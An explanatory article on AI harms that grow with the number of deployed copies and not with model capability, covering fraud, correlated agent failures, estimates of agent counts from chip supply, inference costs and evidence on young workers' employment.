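# AI risks driven by deployment scale rather than frontier capability

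## What makes an AI risk a matter of scale rather than capability?

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) grow with the number of systems that people run, even if nobody builds a more capable one. Examples include software taking over jobs, automated fraud, mass-produced propaganda, public offices overwhelmed by machine-written paperwork, and a gradual shift of decisions away from people. Much of the debate about catastrophe concerns risks that depend on what the best system can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Much AI regulation follows that concern and applies to the companies that build the most capable systems. The two kinds of risk probably need different remedies, because halting the development of better systems would still leave people with the existing ones.

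### Training a model and running it

The core of an AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer feeds the program enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake until the output becomes good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

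Deployment scale is how many copies of a model people run, for how long, and in how many roles. Running a trained model is called inference. The model produces its answer in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Each token uses some inference compute but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so running another copy takes more chips, memory and electricity but no new training. The world's stock of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models without a provider. Developers also build agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

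A training cap is a law or treaty that limits the compute used to train a new model. Caps appeal to regulators because few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, and a run of that size is hard to hide. But a cap applies only to future models, so it doesn't limit the number of copies of a model that a developer has already trained.

### Hold the model fixed, then hold the copies fixed

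A risk is scale-driven if running a thousand times as many copies of today's models, with no improvement in the models themselves, would substantially increase the harm. If the harm would grow substantially only when a much better model replaced today's, with the number of copies unchanged, the risk is capability-driven, and a few runs may be enough to do the damage.

In a phone scam that uses a synthetic copy of a relative's voice, running more copies of the model would probably add more harm than improving it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Perfect cloning would raise that share to 100%, a gain of a quarter. Running a thousand times as many copies of the same model would let a scammer reach up to a thousand times as many people without hiring anyone. Neither figure is an exact measure of the added harm.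 A believable voice does not make a person send money, though a better model might also persuade a doubtful victim. Thefts may grow more slowly than calls, because people become wary and the stolen money still has to pass through a bank account. But the difference between the two figures is large enough to allow for considerable error in both.

The risk that AI will help someone build a biological weapon depends more on capability than on scale. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If a model can't supply a step that a novice needs, a million copies of it mostly can't either. Once a better model can supply that step, one long conversation with a determined person might be enough, and what matters is who has access to the model.

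The number of queries a model handles has some effect on the risk that it gives out dangerous information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model may therefore look safe in a small trial and still give out such information in wide use. The researchers estimated each query's probability of drawing out a harmful answer. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast the behaviour of a large deployment from a small sample. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The experiments measured whether a model would reveal harmful instructions, not whether anyone could use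 them to build a weapon.

The test must multiply the number of copies while holding fixed both the model's weights and the inference compute spent on each task. Spending more inference compute on a task can produce a better result from the same weights, for instance by letting the model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. This is called inference scaling, and it has brought especially large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Putting a thousand copies to work on a single task is therefore closer to using a better model than to running the same model on a thousand tasks.

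According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the number of copies of an AI is an inadequate measure of effective capability, because useful work may depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions, and because parallel copies may coordinate badly. A firm that runs ten times as many agents should not expect ten times the work, though it may well get ten times the exposure to any flaw the agents share.

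### How larger numbers do harm

Scale creates risk most simply by adding up small harms. Suppose 1 task in 100,000 goes wrong and costs someone $100. At a million tasks a day, ten go wrong and the losses are $1,000, while at ten billion tasks a day the same model makes 100,000 errors and the losses are $10 million. The average loss is a tenth of a cent per task in both cases, so individual users have little reason to care, and the people who bear the losses may not be the ones who save time or money by using the model. The developer would also have trouble noticing the problem before deployment. If errors are independent and each task has probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 1% for a trial of 1,000 tasks at this error rate.

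Other harms stay near zero until the volume passes what an institution can handle. If an office can read 1,000 complaints a day, everyone gets an answer when 900 arrive daily. At 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 100 every day and reaches three days' work after a month, even though the complaints may all be honest. People have reason to send more of them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. In a case like this, a rise from 900 to 1,100 complaints a day can do more damage than the earlier doubling from 450 to 900.

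Replacing people with AI can do harm even when every copy performs its task well. A clerk who processes benefit claims also earns a wage, pays tax, and can refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. An agent that processes the claims just as accurately does not bring those things with it. Replacing one clerk changes almost nothing, so the effect depends on the share of roles replaced in an office, an occupation or a whole state. Bengio and colleagues call the far end of this process "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions.

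Finally, some effects arise only when there is more than one system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a single agent as a problem of model risk for the firm that runs it, and a fleet of agents on one shared model as a problem of financial stability. The difference is whether the failures happen together. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 banks each run an agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day, and the other banks can absorb the effects. If all the banks use the same model and the same input causes it to fail, no agent fails for years and then all 1,000 fail on the same morning. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a systematic bias in a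 leading language model would introduce the same error into hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

### From structural risk to diffusion effects

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accident. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Their example was the European railways, which may have contributed to the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on this (still contested) reading the trains helped to bring about a war while running exactly as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their alternative a structural perspective, which assumes that a change in one agent's behaviour would often leave the level of risk about the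 same. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. The structural effects they list include monopoly, the loss of privacy, and the displacement of workers if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

Structural risk overlaps with scale-driven risk, but some structural risks don't require wide deployment. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example, AI might let a state track an opponent's nuclear missiles and submarines, and the opponent, afraid of losing the ability to strike back, might escalate first in a crisis. A handful of very capable systems could bring this about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also trace a fatal 2018 crash, which involved a single Uber self-driving car, to competitive pressure. The car had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because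 they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its rivals. The online post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that if the term covers only risks in which structural causes are especially important, the category has vague boundaries. The fixed-model test also has vague boundaries, since "substantially" is not a number, but it depends on a quantity that someone could try to measure.

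*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a similar idea to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Under the usual "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total effect may be irreversible. In a thought experiment set in 2040, society has been weakened by manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, and automation that has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and a distrustful public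 and quarrelling governments cannot organise a recovery.

Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to this scenario, and parts of it are not about scale. A simultaneous attack on three continents' grids sounds like the work of a very capable system, as do the pathogens that inexpert laboratories design. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. The reply to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms is weaker. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring critical thresholds, but leaves how to set them outside the paper's scope and lists how to identify early warning signals as an open question. The policy conclusion still seems sound. Decisive risks call for central control of advanced development, modelled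 on nuclear non-proliferation, and a training cap is one form of such control. Accumulative risks call for many sectoral bodies that watch their own fields and share data, much as financial regulators do.

By June 2026 the idea had reached the debate over how to regulate models. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that a model's abilities follow mainly from the compute and data used to train it. The paper's authors include Dafoe, and most work at the AI developer Google DeepMind. One limit they expect to matter more in future is "diffusion effects", the aggregate effects of widespread deployment and of interactions between AI systems. They write that diffusion can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict at the level of the model. In the case of the 1,000 banks, whether they fail together depends on how many chose the same model and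 how their agents respond to one another, and a developer can't learn either from studying the weights. Goemans and colleagues give two examples: a monoculture in which one dominant model's subtle flaws turn up everywhere, and cascading failures among agents in financial markets. They measure neither, and they concede that even a present-day baseline is difficult to establish. They still regard regulation of models as useful against particular dangerous capabilities.

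The phrase "systemic risk" can mislead because its meaning varies across this literature. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European Union's AI Act uses it in nearly the opposite sense, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is closer to Bengio and colleagues, and ties the term to widespread deployment and "not exclusively model-level capabilities".

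### Mixed cases

Many real risks respond to both changes in the test. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), most will involve combinations of causes. One reason, given by Goemans and colleagues, is that people will deploy systems more widely as they become more capable, so the effects of diffusion grow along with capability. In automated hacking, for example, a better model finds flaws that a weaker one would miss, more copies of either can search more software, and an attacker can pay for both. Employment is another example, because a more capable model makes more roles worth automating, and the number of jobs lost then depends on how many copies employers use.

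Some risks depend on capability at first and on scale later. Voice-cloning fraud became practical once synthetic speech was good enough to fool a relative. Since then its growth has depended mostly on how many calls fraudsters make, and limits on training future models would come too late to change that.

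## How many AI agents can existing chips run, and what does it cost?

The number of copies of a model that people run depends on the supply of chips and the price of running each copy. Estimates of how many agents existing chips could support range from the equivalent of about a hundred thousand workers for one company to billions worldwide. Much of this range comes from a few assumptions, and a short calculation shows which ones matter.

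### Agents per chip

To produce one token, a model uses each of its active parameters about once. Parameters are mostly the weights, and the active ones are those that the model needs for a given token, since many large models use only some of their parts at a time. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same figure in an estimate from October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* The number of agents that can run at once is then

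agents = (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity in use) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per agent).

A model with 49 billion active parameters needs 98 billion FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second needs 4.9 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or other chips, or idle for lack of demand. If an H100 does useful work at 20% of its peak speed, it supplies 200 trillion FLOP per second, enough for about 40 agents. A company with 200,000 such chips could run about 8 million agents, which would write about 35 trillion tokens a day. That is about as many as Google's models reportedly processed daily in July 2025.

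All of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so the model in the example is at the small end of that range. Epoch AI also assumes that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with the rest of the example unchanged.

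| Assumption changed | Agents per chip | Agents on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 8.2 million |
| 30% of capacity in use | 61 | 12 million |
| 100 tokens a second per agent | 20 | 4.1 million |
| 5% of capacity in use | 10 | 2.0 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 7 | 1.3 million |
| 300 billion active parameters and 5% in use | 1.7 | 330,000 |

### Why memory lowers the count

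The calculation treats arithmetic as the only scarce resource, which is a better fit for a chatbot answering short questions than for an agent. An agent working on a large body of code has to keep the code, its instructions and its own earlier steps in view as context. The model caches intermediate results for every token of context to avoid recomputing them, and it normally reads through that cache each time it writes a new token. The size of the chip's memory and its bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read from memory, then limit the number of agents.

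Suppose the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token of context. A context of 27,000 tokens fills 2.7 gigabytes, and an agent that writes 50 tokens a second reads 135 gigabytes a second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so its bandwidth allows about 25 agents. With 262,000 tokens of context, each agent fills 26 gigabytes and reads 1.3 terabytes a second, so the chip can serve two or three. The company with 200,000 chips could then run about 500,000 agents instead of 8 million, and this estimate leaves out the memory and bandwidth that the model's weights take up. Some models compress the cache or read only part of it, which would raise the number. Pauses while an agent waits for a program to finish would also raise it, because the chip can write tokens for another agent in the meantime.

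Both context lengths are plausible. NVIDIA describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions in which requests average about 27,000 tokens and go up to 131,000. Epoch AI's newer measure of chip performance assumes 262,000. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the new measure is meant to include memory and communication between chips, which a count of FLOP per second misses. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that memory needs also differ among chatbots, coding agents, web-browsing agents and agents that operate a computer.

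The total inference capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of only 2.6 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. According to the report, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, should serve eight times as many agents as an H200, from the preceding Hopper generation. In a test with a real model, though, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since the next generation of Nvidia chips should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times per chip.

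### Chips left over from training

A developer that has just trained a frontier model owns or rents a very large number of chips, which it can then use to run the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run "millions of instances of it" at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size he expects by about 2027. Holden Karnofsky made the same argument about leftover chips earlier, in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. For GPT-4, an older model, *Counting AGIs* estimates about 300,000 copies running in parallel, each writing 10 words a second.

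The formula can produce Amodei's figure of millions of copies under favourable assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast. 200,000 chips could run nearly 5 million copies of the example model at ten times human speed, or fewer than 500,000 at a hundred times. Long contexts would cut both numbers by a factor of about 16. "Millions" therefore seems plausible for a large cluster of new chips but doubtful for 200,000 H100s running agents with long contexts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* goes further and predicts a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of a leading company's compute by the end of 2027, but it assumes specialised chips and significant gains in algorithmic efficiency.

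Epoch AI estimated the number of OpenAI's "digital workers" from the amount of work its models do rather than the number of copies running, starting with how many tokens they produce. About 480,000 H100-equivalents of inference hardware, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, would produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, comes to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion, which is about what 4.4 million agents would produce running nonstop at 50 tokens a second.

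It then converted tokens into workdays in two ways. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a workday is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. That makes a workday 800,000 to 8 million tokens and lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method divides a company's compute by an estimate of what the human brain uses, and gives only about 100,000. All these figures apply only to tasks that the model can do, so they are poor estimates of how many employees it could replace.

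Newer hardware has raised the totals a good deal. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production. It converts the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 into chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. The result is 33 million to 171 million frontier agents running at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Working 168 hours a week, they would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

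With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, more than several years of chip production would. But the cheaper model is lower quality. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle for a time.

### How the same ability gets cheaper

Developers can cut the cost of running a model in several ways. The simplest is batching, which means processing many users' requests together. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory whether it is answering one person or a hundred, so batching spreads the cost of each fetch across more users. Each user waits a little longer, which is one reason fast answers cost more.

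Caching matters most for agents. An agent that takes 100 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens at each step would process 5 million tokens without a cache, but with one it processes those 50,000 tokens once and then only new tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes long agent sessions in which more than 95% of the input came from the cache. Cached text still takes up memory, so caching eases the shortage of computing power but worsens the shortage of memory.

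Engineers can also store each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter, usually with a small loss in quality, and new chips have circuits that work directly on the shorter numbers. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. If the small model has a fifth as many active parameters, each token takes a fifth as much arithmetic. Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, but the training run is usually much smaller than the original model's.

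Better chips and software account for much of the rest. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a GB300 system cuts the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with the Hopper generation. For work that needs quick responses, software improvements alone made the earlier GB200 up to five times faster in four months. These are a manufacturer's best cases. Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip, from H200 to GB300, is a more cautious guide, although it measures throughput rather than cost. These gains matter for scale-driven risk because they apply to models that already exist. A company that never trained another model could still run more copies each year for the same money.

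### How fast prices are falling

Published estimates of how quickly inference prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI has reported that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used current and historical prices for running benchmarks (standard tests of ability). It found that prices fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill that costs had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. According to Epoch AI, the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so quickly.

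A task that costs $10 today would cost 40 cents in two years if prices fell fivefold a year, about 6 cents if they fell thirteenfold, and practically nothing if they fell 900-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. If the price of a token falls tenfold but newer models use five times as many tokens to finish the same job, the cost of the job only halves. Someone deciding whether to hand work to an agent cares about the cost of the whole job, so the newer estimates of 5- to 13-fold a year seem the better guide.

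These figures compare the price of reaching a given benchmark score at different dates, and the cheapest model to reach it this year may not have existed last year. Some of the decline therefore comes from training smaller, better models, and prices would probably fall more slowly if training stopped altogether. Benchmarks also have checkable answers, unlike much office work, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may do worse on the job.

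The best models can be scarce and expensive even if moderately capable agents are cheap and plentiful. The MIT researchers point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. Shortages could also raise prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a future in which people willing to pay bid up the price of frontier models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Since those smaller models soon catch up with today's frontier, everyday users might lose little.

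### When each task uses more compute

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that inference scaling reduces the number of copies the same chips can run. If a developer reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute per task instead of training a bigger model, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and the 8 million agents in the example would become 80,000. Ord notes that it may be better to think of the same number of copies running 100 times more slowly, but either way they do a hundredth as much work per day.

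Epoch AI estimated that a software task that takes an engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 in wages. With 100 times the inference compute, the task would cost $100 to $1,000, and the engineer would be cheaper. Ord therefore expects that the first systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do, at least for a while. That would leave time to study them before they spread.

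Agents already use far more compute than chatbots. According to Quartz (2026), researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks consume 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning. A chip that can serve many conversations may therefore complete only a few coding tasks in the same time. Cached tokens make the difference in cost smaller than the difference in tokens.

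Ord's argument weakens the claim that a new model will immediately appear in millions of copies, but it applies less to harms that need only cheap, ordinary output. Users can choose how much inference to spend, and he gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple, intuitive task. A scam message or a routine complaint needs little reasoning, so the sender need not pay for more. Falling prices also reduce the advantage of human labour over time. If costs keep falling tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase in inference per task delays affordability by about two years.

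### Actual use

Most of this capacity is potential. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of it earned money at current prices, developers would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand may therefore fall short of supply. If so, prices would probably have to drop, making agents cheap for everyone, including people who want them for fraud.

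AI use at work appears to be growing rapidly from a modest base. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. "Scaling" is the companies' own description and could cover anything from a few departments to most of the business. Quilici and colleagues write that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

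Traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, suggest that agents now use more tokens than people. In August 2026, agents accounted for a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Agent traffic had grown 14-fold since February, and human traffic 2.8-fold. But Tom's Hardware also reports that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. That leaves at most 1.1 trillion uncached tokens, fewer than the human total, though some of the human tokens may have been cached too. OpenRouter is also only one platform, and it infers from usage patterns whether a person or an agent sent each request.

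Developers still use much of their hardware for purposes other than running models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in autumn 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. If OpenAI had stopped training and used all of its chips to run models, it could have run about 2.3 times as many copies. Halting training could therefore increase deployment in the short run, unless the developer had no customers for the extra capacity.

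OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At 40 agents per chip, they could run 600 million copies of the example model, or about 40 million with long contexts. Many of those chips are already used for other work, and their owners would need a reason to switch them to agents.

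## Is wide use of AI displacing workers?

An AI agent displaces a worker only when an employer chooses it over a person, however many agents the world's chips could run. Employers don't appear to have done that on a large scale yet. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI, but they do show a widening shortfall of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations that AI could affect most. Economists disagree about how much of that shortfall AI has caused.

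### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. The model divides work into tasks and assigns each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer hours of human work for the same output, which is called the displacement effect. But output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This is called the productivity effect. Over time, firms also create new tasks in which people have an advantage.

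Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks who divide their time equally among ten tasks, and AI takes over four of the tasks. The office then needs 60 clerks to process the same number of claims, or 70 if checking the AI's decisions takes as long as one of the old tasks did. To keep all 100 clerks with that checking included, it would have to process 43% more claims, and cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents. A web design office might find the extra customers more easily.

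*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, among the factors that determine whether higher productivity raises or lowers employment in an occupation. If each worker produces *g* times as much and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by a factor of *g* and sales rise by a factor of *g*^*e*, where *e* is the elasticity. Employment therefore changes by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1). When productivity doubles, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts employment by 29%, an elasticity of 1 leaves it unchanged, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises it by 41%.

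AI can also greatly increase one kind of output while adding much less to the final product. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to release software, and design, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the whole job takes 22% less time and the team can release about 29% more software. Someone who counted only lines of code would badly overestimate how many developers the firm could do without. The gain would be smaller if reviewers had to spend longer on the extra code.

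### Compute as a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes the task model to its limit. He imagines an economy in which AI can do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough compute, and in which the stock of compute keeps growing. For each kind of work,

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α),

where α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. A person who does the work saves α units of compute, which can do something useful elsewhere. If a unit of compute adds an amount A to the economy's output, the person is worth A × α to an employer. A worker who asked for more would lose the job to a machine, and at any lower wage employers would bid against each other for workers. Wages therefore settle at

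wage = A × α,

where α refers to the most compute-hungry work that the person can do, since that is where a person saves the most.

This result holds for work that people and machines both do. Restrepo expects machines to enter all "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as energy production, logistics and scientific research. People may keep some "supplementary" work to themselves, and he suggests the arts and hospitality as possible examples. The same ceiling would apply to their pay, because automating the work would become worthwhile if pay rose above A × α.

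In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers, chips can do all the work. Each chip adds $50 a day to output, and two chips can replace one worker. Each worker earns $100 a day however many chips there are, but the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls a great deal as chips are added.

| Chips | Daily output | Total daily wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
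| 2,000 | $110,000 | $10,000 | 9% |
| 20,000 | $1,010,000 | $10,000 | 1% |

Every row uses the same model, and only the number of chips grows. The owners of the chips receive all the additional income. The workers are no poorer, but almost none of the economy depends on them any more, which may also weaken their political influence. A better model would change α. If one chip could replace a worker, the ceiling would fall towards $50 a day but not reach it, because each chip would do more and so be worth more.

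Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI. A group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy their combined wages must be at least as high as they were. He concedes that the argument breaks down if production also needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI should also help to expand those supplies. The argument applies only to total wages, so particular workers can still lose heavily.

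Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also rank tasks by the compute needed to automate them, but their results are less reassuring. In their model, labour stays scarce and wages stay high while only some tasks are automated. Beyond a threshold, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and wages fall steeply to the cost of having a machine do the same work. This can happen before machines do everything. Restrepo's guarantee compares wages with their level before AI, not with a peak reached partway through automation, so it doesn't rule out such a fall.

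Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 FLOP per second and cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Even at the lower figure, matching the brains of a billion people would take 10^25 FLOP per second, ten thousand times present capacity. However, AI can do some office tasks with far less compute than a brain uses, and can't yet do others with any amount. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that perception and handling objects may need much more compute than mathematics or logic. If so, people could keep doing physical work for a long time. If compute also stopped growing, they could do so indefinitely, and labour's share of income would stay above zero.

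### Two routes to automation

Before the limit is reached, either chips or software can hold automation back, and Restrepo works out both cases. In a compute-binding transition, AI can already do the work, but chips are too scarce to make it worthwhile. As the stock of chips grows, firms automate more tasks, starting with those that need the least compute, and workers shift gradually to the remaining tasks. Their pay may fall for a time, but without sudden changes, and total wages rise throughout.

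In an algorithm-binding transition, chips are plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, so employment in that task drops at once. When a worker's last remaining task is automated, their wage falls suddenly because the scarcity that kept it up has disappeared.

The first case is a scale-driven risk, and the second is closer to a capability-driven one. Halting training would remove much of the second risk, but the first could continue with existing models as manufacturers produce more chips. In Restrepo's model, the scale-driven case is less disruptive because workers have time to move to other work. The actual path will probably mix the two. The model also leaves out the time firms take to reorganise around a technology they already have.

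### The shortfall among young workers

The most detailed evidence on current employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

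Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between two sides of a comparison, not the share of these jobs that AI removed. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes a care assistant, one side falls and the other rises, so the gap counts the move twice. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew.

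Employers seem to have reduced hiring rather than dismissed staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separation rates, which cover resignations and dismissals, fell for young workers in both exposed and less exposed jobs, while hiring diverged between the two groups. Their base pay hardly differed, although the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations.

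The researchers also used data from Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect the two groups differently. The drop for young workers in the most exposed jobs was also largest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but those states probably differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

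### Education, the pandemic and national surveys

The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. The most serious is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the apparent effect of AI may partly reflect something else that has hurt graduates. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 percentage points in their main sample. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, it fell to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a second sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

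Neither figure is clearly right. AI may be best at reproducing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the real effect. If pandemic schooling or some other shock made graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The authors treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

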